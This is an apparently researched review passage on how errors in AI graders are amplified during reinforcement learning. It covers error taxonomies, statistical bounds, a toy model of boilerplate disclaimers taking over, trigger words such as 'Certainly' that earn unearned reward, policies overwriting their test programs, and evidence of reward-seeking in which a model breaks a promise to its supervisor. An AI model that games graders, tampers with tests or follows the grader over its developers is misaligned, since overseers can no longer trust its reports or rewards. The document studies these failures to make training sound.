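The estimate in the middle column assumes that 30% of the medical criteria were met, which is close to the 29% of rubric weight that the panel awarded the same untrained model in a separate analysis. If so, GPT-4o-mini wrongly denied credit in 6.8% of all verdicts and wrongly gave it in 10.3%. It would then have given credit in 33.5% of cases, and 31% of that credit would have been undeserved. Its false-positive rate would be about 15% (10.3 out of 70) and its false-negative rate about 23% (6.8 out of 30).

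Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never rejects a criterion that holds, but only because it accepts most criteria. Under the same assumption, it would accept about half of the criteria that fail.

The choice of grader should depend partly on the direction of its errors. On medical criteria, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B agree with the panel almost equally often (91.0% and 90.4% of the time), but GPT-5-mini makes more false positives and GPT-OSS-20B makes more false negatives. Every criterion in these rubrics has a positive weight, so only a false positive can produce undeserved reward. On this evidence, GPT-OSS-20B is the safer grader despite its slightly lower agreement. For a proposition with a negative weight, such as "Disallowed Content", GPT-5-mini would be the safer choice.

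Results from one subject don't carry over to another. GPT-4o-mini's false positives nearly double between the medical and science prompts, while GPT-5's hardly change.

All of these figures assume that the panel is correct. To test that assumption, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for "pass" and "fail". The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which the researchers place in the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which confirms that it is a worse grader than the panel members.

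GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The experts' labels therefore give no reason to think the panel grades better than GPT-OSS-120B, and some of the errors in GPT-OSS-120B's row may be the panel's own. The comparison used different rubrics and responses from older GPT-4 models, so it can't show how many of those errors are the panel's.

### Six ways to credit a criterion that fails

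An error rate shows how often a grader is wrong but not which responses cause the errors. From four training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that all three panel members rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on the structural reason for the mistake. The researchers grouped these sentences into six patterns, and a smaller model assigned each case to one of them.

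The table gives each pattern's share of the cases. The propositions and responses are invented and draw on the earlier examples of the locked flat and the yellow mushroom.

| Pattern | Share | Proposition: "The response..." | Response that the grader wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing conjunct:** one of two required parts is absent | 32.9% | declines to explain how to open the lock and suggests a lawful alternative | "Try the landlord first. If nobody answers, here is how to open the lock." |
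| **Incomplete list:** there are fewer items than required | about 3% | gives three reasons why the identification is uncertain | "I can't see the underside, and the colour varies with age." |
| **Inferred content:** the required statement never appears, but the context suggests it | 17.9% | states that it will not help | "Entering someone's flat without permission is a crime." |
| **Missing support:** the main claim appears without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% | says the identification may be wrong because the gills are not visible | "This may not be a chanterelle." |
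| **Substituted concept:** a related idea stands in for the required one | about 8% | expresses doubt about which species it is | "This is a chanterelle, though I'm not sure how long it will keep." |
| **Topical match:** the response covers the subject but not the point | 21.1% | names a feature that separates chanterelles from jack-o'-lanterns | "People often confuse chanterelles with jack-o'-lanterns, so take care." |

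The most common pattern, accounting for a third of the undeserved credits, was giving credit to responses that met only some parts of a criterion. The grading prompt explicitly instructed graders to consider every part and to answer "true" only if the response met all of them, so an instruction to be thorough is not enough to prevent the error.

The prompt also made an exception for examples introduced with "such as" or "including", so a response didn't have to mention them all. "Gives reasons such as the lighting, the angle and the age of the specimen" therefore requires much less than "gives three reasons", and a labeller has to know which one the developer meant before calling a verdict wrong.

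The patterns overlap. The example of missing support could equally count as a missing conjunct, since the proposition requires both a doubt and a reason. The sorting also relied partly on the graders' explanations, which may not reflect what produced their verdicts. The exact shares are therefore less informative than their similarity between graders. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

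That makes the list a useful guide to building a gold set for almost any grader. For each proposition, the developer can write several failing responses for every pattern that applies and report the false-positive rate on each group. However, the list covers only undeserved credit, not the ways a grader overlooks a fault such as disallowed content.

### Measured errors on refusals

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) checked a refusal grader against human judgment. They asked 26 models survey questions about social values in the Middle East and North Africa, where a valid answer was a point on a scale. The grader identified refusals using a search for stock phrases and a small language model, Gemma-3-4B. Three people then reviewed 500 responses that the grader had labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27.2%)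 contained a substantive answer.

The reviewers almost never disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.976, so the result is unlikely to reflect a vague definition. In the typical mistake, a model gave a point on the scale in the middle of a long hedge, and the grader responded to the hedge. This is the same confusion as in the locked-flat example.

The 27.2% is the share of "refusal" verdicts that were wrong. It differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of all non-refusals that the grader labelled as refusals. It also doesn't measure missed refusals, because the reviewers saw only responses that the grader had labelled as refusals.

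The figure may also be too low for the full dataset. Zahraei and colleagues wrote rules to detect mislabelled refusals, and people confirmed 89% of the cases they flagged in the sample. The rules flagged 27.6% of the sample but 36.5% of all 218,901 labelled refusals. A simple random sample of 500 would very rarely differ from the whole by that much, so the sample probably contained too few of the difficult responses.

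The errors were concentrated in the responses of two models. Correcting the labels reduced the gap between refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. Both models tend to write long, hedged answers that stray from the question. For the other 24 models, the gap was stable or rose slightly. A grader's error rate thus depends on which model's responses it grades, and a rate measured on one model's style may not hold for a policy that writes differently.

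Where human labels are scarce, researchers often compare two graders instead. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B to sort millions of responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Their labels agreed closely on refusals of harmless requests (kappa = 0.847), and the refusal rates they assigned to each model were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990). On a benchmark about hate speech, the two rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 8.61% and 8.71%.

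For unsafe compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. One grader found it in 0.11% of a model's responses to harmful prompts, and the other found it in 1.12% of the same model's responses. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the two disagreed mostly about responses that gave indirect help, contained a partial disclaimer or opened with a safety warning. In these responses, what the model says it is doing differs from the help it gives, and a policy stands to gain most from a wrong verdict. An audit that reported only the agreement on refusals would make the graders look reliable.

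We can't tell from this study's human check which grader was right. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases in which the graders disagreed, and reported agreeing with Llama in 47 and with Qwen in 41. If the graders' labels always differed, those two counts could add up to at most 50, but they add up to 88. The researcher may have compared only whether a response was safe, which would make "refusal" and "safe compliance" the same label, but the paper does not explain the figures.

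### Measured errors on hedges and abstentions

The score of 99.1% on "Disclaimer" is encouraging, but that proposition covers boilerplate, which is probably the easiest kind of hedge to recognise. The score doesn't show much about how well a grader can tell whether a doubt applies to a specific claim. Zahraei and colleagues' study gives reason for caution, since their grader missed an answer when enough hedging surrounded it. A developer who rewards claim-specific uncertainty will need to measure the grader's errors on that proposition separately.

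For abstention, some researchers avoid the problem by replacing the grader with a program. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to write "I don't know" in a marked box when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. A program checks the box for those words, and a label in the dataset records whether the question had an answer.

This check makes no mistakes about the required form, but it misses abstentions worded differently. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded the word "Abstain" during training. To compare models, they used GPT-4o as a judge instead, because a model that had never learned the keyword might still explain that it couldn't solve the problem yet.

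A program also can't check whether the model has identified what is missing. One example in *Abstain-R1* asks for the value of *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. A model could correctly write "I don't know" and then ask for something irrelevant. Liang and colleagues therefore gave 0.3 points for the abstention and another 0.7 if a language model judged that the explanation matched a reference. For training they chose a grader with 3 billion parameters because they expected its strictness to reduce reward hacking. In effect they accepted more false negatives to get fewer false positives. They evaluated the trained model with o4-mini, which they considered closer to human judgement.

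Neither paper reports in its main text how often its language-model judge agreed with people. Liang and colleagues report that their model abstained and correctly explained the problem on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, but the margin of error from the judge is unknown.

### How many labelled responses are enough

A measured error rate is an estimate from a sample, and for rare properties the sample is often small. Suppose a gold set for "the response refuses" contains 30 refusals and 300 other responses. The grader misses one refusal and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 99.7%, but its false-negative and false-positive rates are much less certain than that high accuracy implies.

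A Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for a proportion even when the sample is small or the proportion is close to zero:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of responses and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the grader misses one of 30 refusals, the observed false-negative rate is 3.3% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%.

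The false-positive rate can be estimated more precisely because there are more responses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent responses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so rates much above 1% are unlikely. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.3%. In general, *n* responses without an error give an upper bound of about 3/*n*, so a developer would need about 3,000 error-free responses to show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

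Even the 1% bound applies only to responses like those in the sample. Suppose 10 of the 300 open with an apology and then give the instructions. The grader got all 10 right, but the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 26% on its error rate for that group. The grader could therefore accept a quarter of the responses the developer is most worried about and still be consistent with the gold set. Sixty such responses without an error would lower the bound to about 5%.

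Published error bars can understate the uncertainty. Mu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for the 99.1% on "Disclaimer", which is what a sample of 518 would produce. But they use that proposition only for soft refusals, and the gold set has 118 of those. The largest grader's scores on all six propositions about the style of a soft refusal also correspond to whole numbers out of 116, with "Disclaimer" at 115. The sample was therefore probably about 116 responses, which would make the standard error roughly twice as large. The Wilson interval for 115 out of 116 runs from 95.3% to 99.8%.

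These formulas assume that the responses are independent and the labels are correct. Three hundred variations on ten templates contain much less information than 300 unrelated responses. If 2% of the gold set is mislabelled, a developer can't use it to establish that a grader is wrong less than 1% of the time. A developer who computes 95% intervals for 21 propositions should also expect about one of them, on average, to miss the true value.

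A gold set full of deliberately misleading responses contains far more of them than the policy produces, so it can't show how often the grader errs in practice. To measure that, the developer also needs to label a random sample of the policy's own responses. It's better to report the two results separately. If the grader fails on 20% of the misleading responses and 0.5% of the random ones, a pooled error rate would depend mainly on how many of each the developer labeled.

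## How reinforcement learning multiplies a grading error

A false-positive rate is an average over a set of responses, and training changes the set. Each update makes the responses that scored above average more likely, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The update uses only the score, so it reinforces mistaken credit as strongly as deserved credit. If the grader gives too much credit to some kind of response, responses of that kind make up more of each batch, and wrong verdicts become more common even though the grader hasn't changed.

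An error rate measured before training therefore describes responses that the policy will mostly stop producing. It can quickly go out of date, as an invented example shows.

### A 2% habit that takes over

The proposition is "the response expresses uncertainty where the evidence is weak", and the evidence is weak on every prompt. Before training, the policy produces three kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Has the property? | Share at the start | Grader accepts |
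|---|---|---|---|
| Real hedge | Yes | 20% | 90% |
| Confident claim with a boilerplate disclaimer | No | 2% | 95% |
| Plain confident answer | No | 78% | 1% |

Out of 1,000 responses, the grader accepts 180 of the 200 real hedges, 19 of the 20 disclaimers and about 8 of the 780 plain answers. Most developers would be happy with this grader, which is right about 953 responses (95% accuracy) and wrongly accepts about 27 of the 800 without a real hedge (a 3.4% false-positive rate).

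Now suppose that the reward is 1 when the grader accepts a response and 0 when it doesn't, and that training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, as Rad, Filom and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* (2026):

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i\,e^{k a_i}}{\sum_j s_j\,e^{k a_j}}$$

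Here *s*ᵢ is the old share of a kind of response, *s*ᵢ′ is its new share and *a*ᵢ is the rate at which the grader accepts it. *k* is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, so the policy can move far to gain reward when *k* is large.

At *k* = 5, the exponential is about 90 for real hedges, 116 for disclaimers and 1.05 for plain answers. Multiplying by the old shares gives 18.0, 2.31 and 0.82, which add up to 21.1. Dividing by that total gives new shares of 85%, 11% and 4%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties.

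| | Start | *k* = 5 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hedges | 20% | 85% | 45% | 6% |
| Disclaimers | 2% | 11% | 55% | 94% |
| Plain answers | 78% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Responses the grader accepts | 21% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 3.4% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 81% | 43% | 10% |

At *k* = 5 the training has worked, in that real hedges have more than quadrupled and only about 12% of the accepted responses should have been rejected. Yet the false-positive rate has risen from 3.4% to 70%, because the plain answers that the grader reliably rejected have nearly disappeared and most of the remaining failures are disclaimers.

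Between *k* = 5 and *k* = 100, real hedges fall from 85% to 6% while the acceptance rate rises from 87% to 95%. Someone watching only the reward would see the run still improving slowly.

The collapse comes from a gap of five percentage points. The grader accepts disclaimers 95% of the time and real hedges 90% of the time, so the ratio of disclaimers to real hedges grows by a factor of *e*^(0.05*k*). That is only 1.3 at *k* = 5, but it is 12 at *k* = 50 and 148 at *k* = 100. Disclaimers overtake real hedges at

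$$k^* = \frac{\ln(s_{\text{hedge}}/s_{\text{disclaimer}})}{a_{\text{disclaimer}} - a_{\text{hedge}}} = \frac{\ln 10}{0.05} \approx 46$$

The point at which disclaimers take over depends only on the logarithm of their starting share. If they began at 0.2% instead of 2%, they would still take over, at about *k* = 92. The gap between the acceptance rates matters much more. If a stricter grader accepted only 45% of real hedges, disclaimers would overtake them before *k* = 5. A grader that often misses the real property can therefore do as much harm as one that accepts imitations.

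The outcome reverses if the grader instead accepts 95% of real hedges and 90% of disclaimers. Real hedges then reach 90% at *k* = 5 and 99% at *k* = 50. The false-positive rate still climbs to 90%, but it applies to very few responses. Before training, this grader would look almost the same as the original, with an accuracy of 96% instead of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3.2% instead of 3.4%. A developer would need to label roughly 430 real hedges and 430 disclaimers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 95% acceptance at the 5% significance level.

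Some of the example's assumptions make the grader look more reliable than it would be in practice. The example treats all disclaimers as alike, but a real policy can vary the wording and settle on the version the grader accepts most often. Other assumptions make the outcome look worse than it would be. In the example, no other proposition affects the reward, but policies are selected on the total reward across propositions. If a second proposition lowered the reward for boilerplate disclaimers by an average of 0.1, they would earn 0.85, less than real hedges would earn.

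The formula also describes where training would end up, not how fast. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO without a penalty, how fast each kind of response grows also depends on how common it already is. Disclaimers at 2% would therefore grow much more slowly at first than real hedges at 20%. Disclaimers would still dominate eventually, because the grader accepts them most often, but a training run of ordinary length might stop before then.

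### Random errors and Youden's J

In the example, the grader's mistakes are concentrated on one kind of response. If they were random, the grader would accept every response without the property at the same rate, and no choice of wording could win undeserved credit. Rad and colleagues worked out what happens in that case. Their answer depends on a single number, Youden's J:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

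TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of good responses that the grader accepts (1 minus the false-negative rate), and FPR is the false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and negative for one that accepts bad responses more often than good ones.

For a prompt on which a share *p* of the policy's responses are bad, they show that GRPO changes the share at the rate

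$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad responses die out, and noise only slows the process. With a J of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as long. If J is below zero, bad responses take over. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate".

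They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
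| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. All the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so the table doesn't show whether a noisy run would eventually catch up with a clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. According to their equations, it wouldn't catch up with a KL penalty, because the policy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J.

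At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their results for the end of training, but those results seem to imply the opposite, since they predict that accuracy approaches 100% faster at the end when there are no false negatives. The start of training explains the difference better. On a prompt where 87% of responses are wrong, a grader with many false positives rewards many wrong responses, which makes *σ* larger. By the equation above, learning therefore starts about 2.3 times faster in the run with only false negatives.

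In the hedging example, J falls from 0.87 before training to 0.20 by *k* = 5 and reaches zero when *k* is about 7. The false-positive rate is then 90%, so the grader accepts responses without the property as often as it accepts real hedges. Real hedges peak at that point, at 87% of all responses, and then decline. Rad and colleagues' equation allows for this decline because it gives the direction of learning at each moment and lets the error rates change, but their experiments held the rates fixed. A developer who relied on this theory and measured J only before training would expect steady improvement, because a single measurement can't reveal that J is about to change sign.

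Rad and colleagues' equations are a form of replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how natural selection spreads types with above-average fitness. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive another result from biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, which here means reward. They found that the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

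The equation applies to any trait, including ones that the reward does not score. If real hedges tend to be longer than plain answers, rewarding hedges will make responses longer, even though no proposition is about length. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. A rise in boilerplate during training therefore does not by itself prove exploitation, because disclaimers could also spread by tending to appear in the same responses as real hedges.

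### Errors that the policy can reproduce

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of random and systematic grading errors. In the paper, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the response or prompt, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

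They chose sums with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers perfectly. They then added one known error at a time to the checker and trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
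| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo finished 13.5 points behind the clean run when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models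 could then learn the arithmetic.

With systematic false positives, the models could earn full reward without doing the sums. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning plateaued. Learning also plateaued when the word "Certainly" earned full reward whatever the answer. The models put the word at the start of an otherwise sensible calculation, and better answers earned no more reward.

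The word "python" led to collapse because the models wrote it with something that looked like code, followed by a made-up output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. Training reinforced this whole pattern and weakened the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues use a quantity called conditional advantage to tell these cases apart:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{y\ \text{contains}\ t} A^*(y)$$

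The sum runs over the *n*ₜ responses that contain the trigger *t*, and *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that a perfect checker would have given response *y*. *C*(*t*) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. To test how well *C*(*t*) predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo with 51 three-word trigger phrases, one per run. The table below shows the four they give as examples, with the share of answers that were correct at the end in the last column.

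| Trigger phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally bad signs, but only the more common one caused a collapse, where the model kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rarer phrase disappeared because the model learned to get sums right faster than it learned to use the phrase.

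The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of these results. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. That halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but OLMo ended up worse than when the checker accepted near misses on both sides. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error kept pushing the model to overestimate or underestimate.

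A trigger also has to earn undeserved credit often enough for a model to learn to exploit it. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, training was very slow but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends on the true rewards, not on how often the trigger is rewarded. A more likely reason is that a correct answer always earned full reward, so a trigger rewarded half the time became the worse option once the model could do the sums. This explanation is still incomplete, because the two models got only 21% and 16% of the sums right before training, so a 50% chance of reward should have been attractive at first.

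A policy can't exploit a trigger it never produces. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve was close to that of a run with a perfect checker. In Rad and colleagues' equations, too, a kind of response that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. But a policy can still learn to exploit a kind of response whose starting share is too small to show up in a gold set, because a training run samples many more responses than anyone labels.

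In the hedging example, disclaimers take over because the grader accepts them more often than it accepts real hedges. They are rare at the start and always wrong, so their conditional advantage is negative, and going by the phrase "let me verify", they ought to be harmless. A trigger couldn't take over this way in these arithmetic runs because the checker accepted every correct answer, so a trigger could at best tie with a correct answer. A language model grading a loosely defined property isn't guaranteed to accept every correct answer, so a rare disclaimer could be more dangerous than the arithmetic results suggest.

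But arithmetic is harder than hedging. An untrained model that tries to do a sum usually fails and earns nothing, so it has more to gain from "python". A model that tries to express real uncertainty may succeed most of the time, in which case it would gain less from imitating it. Which of these differences matters more probably varies by proposition.

### How far the wider evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, published up to September 2026. They concluded that how often an error occurs matters less than whether a policy can learn to trigger it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can trigger may cause plateaus or collapse even if they are rare at first. Errors that a policy can't trigger either lower accuracy gradually or stay limited. In one study of programming tasks, faulty unit tests raised the training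 reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the undeserved credit did not grow over 800 steps.

The theory based on J fits some experimental results but not others. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still went from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. This agrees with the theory, because J was still positive, at 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the same benchmark with completely random rewards, where J is zero and the theory predicts no learning. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen much of the benchmark, as suggested by its ability to reconstruct more than half of the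 problems from their opening words.

The policy's existing tendencies also matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy could overwrite the program that tested its code. Researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance levelled off. With so few models, the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a small initial share of cheating can be enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

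The review also supports the claim that error rates shift, though less firmly than the claim that structure matters. The share of wrong answers rejected by one grader that worked without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger. That measurement didn't involve reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi treat the shift as a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a weak proposition grader give undeserved credit more often over a run.

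Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and grader. This review is organised around a distinction between random and systematic errors that comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Gupta and Joshi point out that no one has extended Rad and colleagues' analysis to response-dependent errors that a policy can exploit.

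Proposition graders may be more vulnerable than the checkers in most of these studies, because language models acting as graders tend to make false positives, whereas programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly make false negatives. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These figures give little indication of how often graders overlook faults, which is the dangerous error for propositions with a negative weight.

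### Whether the policy needs to know about its grader

In the hedging example, disclaimers spread because the update makes highly rewarded responses more likely. This can happen even if the policy has no representation of a grader, just as a moth's camouflage can improve without the moth knowing anything about birds. An exploited error is therefore not evidence that the policy intended to deceive anyone.

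A policy could learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that ignores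 the grader should not break the promise more often when it believes the grader rewards completion.

They applied the method to checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
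|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training went on. When the documents set authorities other than the grader against each other, the checkpoints' preferences changed comparatively little.

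A separate experiment compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the versions trained to cheat. Training that rewards one kind of exploitation may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, though here the cheating was trained deliberately rather than arising from a rare grading error.

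The method measures behaviour only on the tasks tested, which were nearly all coding, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else about the documents favoured one authority over another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a LessWrong author writing as vigji (2026) tried to replicate the results on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project with a different model and training run, so it doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

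Several groups are trying to explain when it does. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, divides a policy's attempts into reward-seeking ones and others, then lets training select between them, much as the hedging example does with disclaimers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader's preferences earns reward in many different environments.

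In the hedging example, a boilerplate disclaimer earns credit only on the proposition about uncertainty. If a rubric contains dozens of propositions and each prompt uses only a few, training reinforces the disclaimer on a small fraction of prompts. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn credit on every prompt, so it can become common even if it helps only a little each time.

A grading error is less likely to be exploited if its trigger is rare, but reward-seeking weakens this protection. Under blind selection, a policy must produce an exploitable response by chance before training can reinforce it. A policy that reasons about its grader could produce one on purpose, even one that no sample taken before training would have contained.

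## Probing the grader with adversarial responses before training

A gold set tests a grader on responses that people thought to collect, but training will lead the policy to produce others. Before training, a developer can look for grading errors on these by making adversarial responses. It makes sense to start with the probes that take the least effort, so the developer can first edit existing responses, then write new ones around known error patterns, then have a model search for more, and finally check which of the policy's own responses the grader scores highest.

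Ordinary responses hide grading errors because their form usually matches their substance. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that if 80% of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a grader can agree with people just by recognising apologies. Suppose a gold set has 100 refusals, 80 of which open with an apology, and 100 answers, none of which do. A program that only checks for an apology would be 90% accurate, with a kappa of 0.80 and no false positives, but it would accept as a refusal every response that apologises and then gives the instructions.

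Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for graders come from fixed sets of responses. They suspect these rates understate how often a policy will earn undeserved credit, but nobody has measured the gap directly during reinforcement learning.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a response and a copy with one edit. The verdict should change if the edit changes the substance of the response, but not if it changes only the surface, for instance by adding a heading or an apology. Topic, length and quality are nearly identical within a pair, so a flipped verdict must come from the edit or from the grader's inconsistency. Grading the unedited response several times shows how often the verdict flips without an edit.

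The same edit can be superficial for one proposition and substantive for another. For example, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an "apology" to responses that included a statement that the chatbot could not reply, but left the harmful content that followed unchanged. This edit doesn't change how safe the response is, but it should change OpenAI's "Inability to Comply" from false to true because the response now contains that statement. The developer therefore has to decide how each edit should affect each proposition before looking at any verdicts.

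Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 models as judges of safety, using 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts. In one test, the judge compared a response with its edited copy and could call a tie, which was always the right answer. In a more realistic test, the judge compared responses from two models, and the researchers edited all of one model's responses. The table shows the effect of the apology on six judges, in percentage points.

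| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in the edited model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

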